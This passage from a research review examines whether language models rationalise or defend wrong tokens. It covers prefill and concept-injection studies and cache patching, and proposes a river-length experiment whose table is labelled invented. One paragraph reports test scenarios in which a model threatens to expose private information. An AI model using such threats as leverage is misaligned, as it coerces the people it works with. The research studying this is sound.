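In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model would defend a word that someone else had put in its turn. A user asked Claude to say the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, and Lindsey prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer. The user then asked whether Claude had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 usually replied that it was an accident.

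Lindsey then ran the same conversation but added a vector for "bread" to the model's residual stream while it processed the sentence. He computed the vector by subtracting the model's average state before other words from its state when it was about to talk about bread. The model now more often replied that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. In the published example, it then called its own explanation odd and backed away from it.

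The test covered 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting a different word's vector did not have the same effect, so a general disturbance can't explain the result. Injecting the right vector *after* the prefilled word did not have that effect either, so it isn't enough for the concept to be active when the model answers the question about intent. Of the models Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

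In the study described earlier, G. and Lindsey found a related effect by patching the key-value cache. They again asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is", but this time the model also had to report whether someone had prefilled that start. It usually detected the prefill. They then replaced the cached keys and values of the user's words with those from a prompt that asked about haggis. Across five topics, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 before the patch. Afterwards it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

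For all eight topics tested, the reverse patch made the model report a prefill when there had been none, though the patch had to start at different times for different topics. Both kinds of patch could work even when the researchers applied them after the model had finished its answer, which left the answer's text and cached entries unchanged. The model's judgment therefore depended on comparing the answer with what the cache held about the earlier request.

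These experiments show that a model can produce reasons for something it is internally committed to, but not that a written token is enough to cause this. In the studies of steered answers and tool calls, the reasoning came before the answer or the call, so the text did not yet contain anything to defend. In Lindsey's experiment, the word "bread" was in the text every time, but the model usually disowned it unless the matching concept was present in its earlier internal states.

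In ordinary generation, a model that writes "No" probably already gave "No" a higher probability, so the effect of the written word is usually mixed with the effect of that earlier leaning. Sampling can separate them. If a model gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability, the choice between them is random, and any later difference between the "Yes" and "No" continuations must come from the written word.

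### Resampling and blocking whole sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence in a chain of thought affects the rest. They chose ten competition problems that R1-14B solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution by the model to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

One study measured a sentence's effect on the final answer by having the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. Continuations in the second set counted only if they replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. The sentence's importance was the KL divergence between the two sets' distributions of final answers. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that carried out calculations.

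The researchers also blocked all later attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, without changing the text, and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (an average of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). The two methods should disagree somewhat, because resampling lets the intervening text change and so captures a sentence's total effect, while blocking is meant to capture its direct effect.

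In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first proposed 20, since each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits. It then wrote that it would check this, converted the number to decimal and got 19. It noted the contradiction and worked out that the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. Blocking the sentence about rechecking the 20 strongly affected the later sentences in which the model noted and explained the discrepancy. The wrong answer thus influenced text well after it, but that influence led to a correction.

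Bogdan and colleagues did not compare false sentences with matched true ones or count new false claims, and they acknowledge that they did not formally examine error correction. They also warn that blocking gives the model unfamiliar input.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to test whether written text can carry a bias by itself. They gave R1-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and chose 40 chains of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, kept only the beginning of each chain, and had the model continue it 100 times. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

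Once the hint was removed, it could have influenced the model only through the text. But the text contained arguments for the wrong answer, so the model could have reached that answer by following them correctly. The experiment doesn't distinguish this inherited error from new mistakes.

The same study gives a reason to test models with errors they sample themselves. In fictional scenarios where a model could threaten to expose private information, the researchers tried to discourage the threat by adding sentences of doubt or ethical concern to its reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences the same model had written in other contexts had little effect. Sentences sampled from the model at that exact point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the threats. An inserted sentence therefore has to fit the context, even if the same model wrote it.

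### Moving hidden states from reasoning into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched hidden states from a chain of thought into a run that had none. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered every GSM8K problem twice, once with reasoning and once when told to give only the answer. The researchers copied the residual stream from one token of the reasoning into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every reasoning token and about half the layers.

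| Share of problems | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct without reasoning | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gives the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Llama's reasoning ended in a wrong answer on about 200 problems. For all but six of them, at least one patch produced the right answer. The researchers conclude that even failed reasoning often contains states from which the model can reach the solution.

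The last row is less impressive than it looks because each problem gets so many attempts. A chain of 150 tokens and 16 layers allows 2,400 patches. If the patches were independent, a success rate of just 0.2% would produce at least one right answer on 99% of problems. The success rate per patch, which is more informative, was between 18% and 35%, depending on the model and layer. When random vectors of the same length replaced the states behind successful patches, 20.7% of those patches still led to the right answer.

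Some patches may also work by getting the model to restart its reasoning, without carrying any of the solution. Patches from the first quarter of Llama's reasoning succeeded more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), although little of the solution exists that early. When a patch led Llama to write out full reasoning, its answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only an answer. Patching in states from a different problem would test this explanation. Dura and colleagues ran this test in their study of attention heads and found a weaker but still meaningful effect, so part of what their patches carried was not specific to the problem.

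The main limitation for studying errors is that Mehrafarin and colleagues moved states into a fresh prompt without any wrong reasoning. Their results therefore show what can be recovered from a failed chain, but not how a mistake affects the model while the mistake is still in context. They also scored only the final answer. Dura and colleagues likewise compared reasoning with no reasoning, rather than right tokens with wrong ones.

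### An experiment on a single wrong answer

The missing experiment would compare the effects of a right and a wrong answer token in the same context by counting the false claims that follow each. It could use three-option questions, such as which of three rivers is longest. The model would first give a letter, then state each river's length, the country where it rises and the sea it flows into, and finally convert the longest river's length into miles. This format calls for the same number of checkable claims after a right answer as after a wrong one, unlike Zhang and colleagues' questions about primes.

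Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B. The experimenter samples the model's answer repeatedly and keeps the question if the model chooses B and one wrong letter, say C, at least a tenth of the time each. C is a self-sampled error, and A, which the model hardly ever chooses, can serve as an inserted error. Everything the model computes before the letter, including any internal leaning, is identical in the versions with A, B and C, so any difference between them must start with the letter.

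The cache entries don't depend on who wrote the letter, so comparing C with A tests whether a likely error has different consequences from an unlikely one, not whether authorship matters. Defending A may also require larger falsehoods than defending C.

The model may recognize a longer inserted error by its style. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the prefills that opposed its preferences, with no false alarms. It sometimes identified a prefill and followed it anyway, so experiments should record separately whether the model notices an insertion and whether it resists it. When the insertion is a whole reasoning step, *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) suggests comparing the model's own text with a correct insertion, a slightly corrupted one and an irrelevant one of the same length.

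Next, the experimenter patches the cache in the run with C, replacing the keys and values at the letter's position in every layer with those computed for B. Both letters must be single tokens so that all later positions line up.

The timing of the patch matters because later tokens can access the letter only through these entries. If the patch came before any later token had accessed the letter, the model would be in exactly the same state as if the text contained B, and the patch would succeed by definition. The experimenter should therefore put a few fixed words after the letter, such as "Here are the facts about each river:", and apply the patch once the model has processed everything except the final colon. By then, the model's states at the fixed words reflect the wrong letter and can pass its influence on. The colon is processed after the patch because its stream produces the first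 new word.

Let F be the share of continuations with at least one new false claim. The share of the effect that the patch removes is

(F after wrong answer − F after patching) / (F after wrong answer − F after right answer)

If F is 60% after a wrong answer, 20% after a right one and 30% after patching, then patching removes (60 − 30)/(60 − 20), or 75%, of the effect. The other 25% must come through the fixed words. The denominator subtracts 20% because that is the model's ordinary rate of false claims, which the wrong answer did not cause.

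With 400 questions and one independent continuation per version, the 95% interval for the 75% estimate would be about 61% to 89%. If the wrong answer raised the rate of false claims only from 20% to 24%, the interval would extend from below zero to well above 100%, so the ratio is useful only when the wrong answer's initial effect is large.

The same measure can be applied at other positions. The table adds some invented results for comparison.

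| Patch in the run with the wrong letter C | New false claims | Effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% |
| Entries for B at the letter | 30% | 75% |
| Entries from the B run at the fixed words | 50% | 25% |
| Both | 20% | 100% |
| Entries for A at the letter | 58% | 5% |
| Entries from the B run before the letter | 60% | 0% |

Two of these rows check that the experiment works. Patching the letter and the fixed words together must reproduce the result for B, because the model's cache is then identical to the one in the B run. Patching a position before the letter must change nothing, because the two runs are identical there. Patching from A, the other wrong letter, tests whether any swap reduces false claims or only a swap to the right answer. The two partial effects add up to 100% here, but they don't have to. If either route alone can produce the full effect, patching only one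 may appear to do nothing.

A second test is to block attention to the letter. Suppose that blocking lowers F from 60% to 35% after a wrong answer and raises it from 20% to 25% after a right one. The gap between the versions shrinks from 40 points to 10, so blocking removes 75% of the effect. The rise from 20% to 25% measures the harm done by the block itself. To show whether this harm is specific to the letter, the test needs a baseline that blocks attention to a different token that usually receives a similar amount.

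The experimenter should then repeat the patch after one, two and four sentences of the explanation, counting only the claims that come after the patch. By then the model may have written a false length, and any later claim that follows from it is an inherited error. If the patch removes 75% of the effect at the start but only 10% after four sentences, the explanation has replaced the answer as the main influence on later claims.

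A further version could vary the model's internal commitment and the written letter separately. The experimenter would steer the model towards B or C before the letter, stop steering, and then insert either letter. If the model's false claims support the written letter regardless of the steering, the text is responsible for them, whereas the internal commitment is responsible if they support the steered answer regardless of the letter.

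### What the results would mean

The patch can locate the source of an influence but can't identify its kind. Inherited errors also depend on the model reading its earlier answer, so a patch would reduce them too. The experimenter has to sort the later claims to tell the three possibilities apart.

| Difference after a wrong letter | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The only later error is that the model converts the chosen river's length instead of the longest river's | Inherited error |
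| More false claims of every kind, including countries and seas | Reinforcement that goes beyond defending the answer |
| More false lengths that make the chosen river the longest, but no other new errors | Rationalisation, which also counts as reinforcement |
| In a free explanation, more selective use of true facts that favour the chosen river | Rationalisation without reinforcement |
| No difference, or an open correction | None of the three |

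The claim "C is longer than B" is inherited because it follows directly from the wrong answer, but a specific false length for C is new because the wrong answer doesn't imply it.

The patch from the other wrong letter could provide the strongest evidence of rationalisation. The text would still give C as the answer, but the cache would hold A. If the model then gave false lengths that made river A the longest, it would be fitting the lengths to whichever answer was in the cache. If false claims stayed just as common but favoured no particular river, a general rise in errors would be the better explanation.
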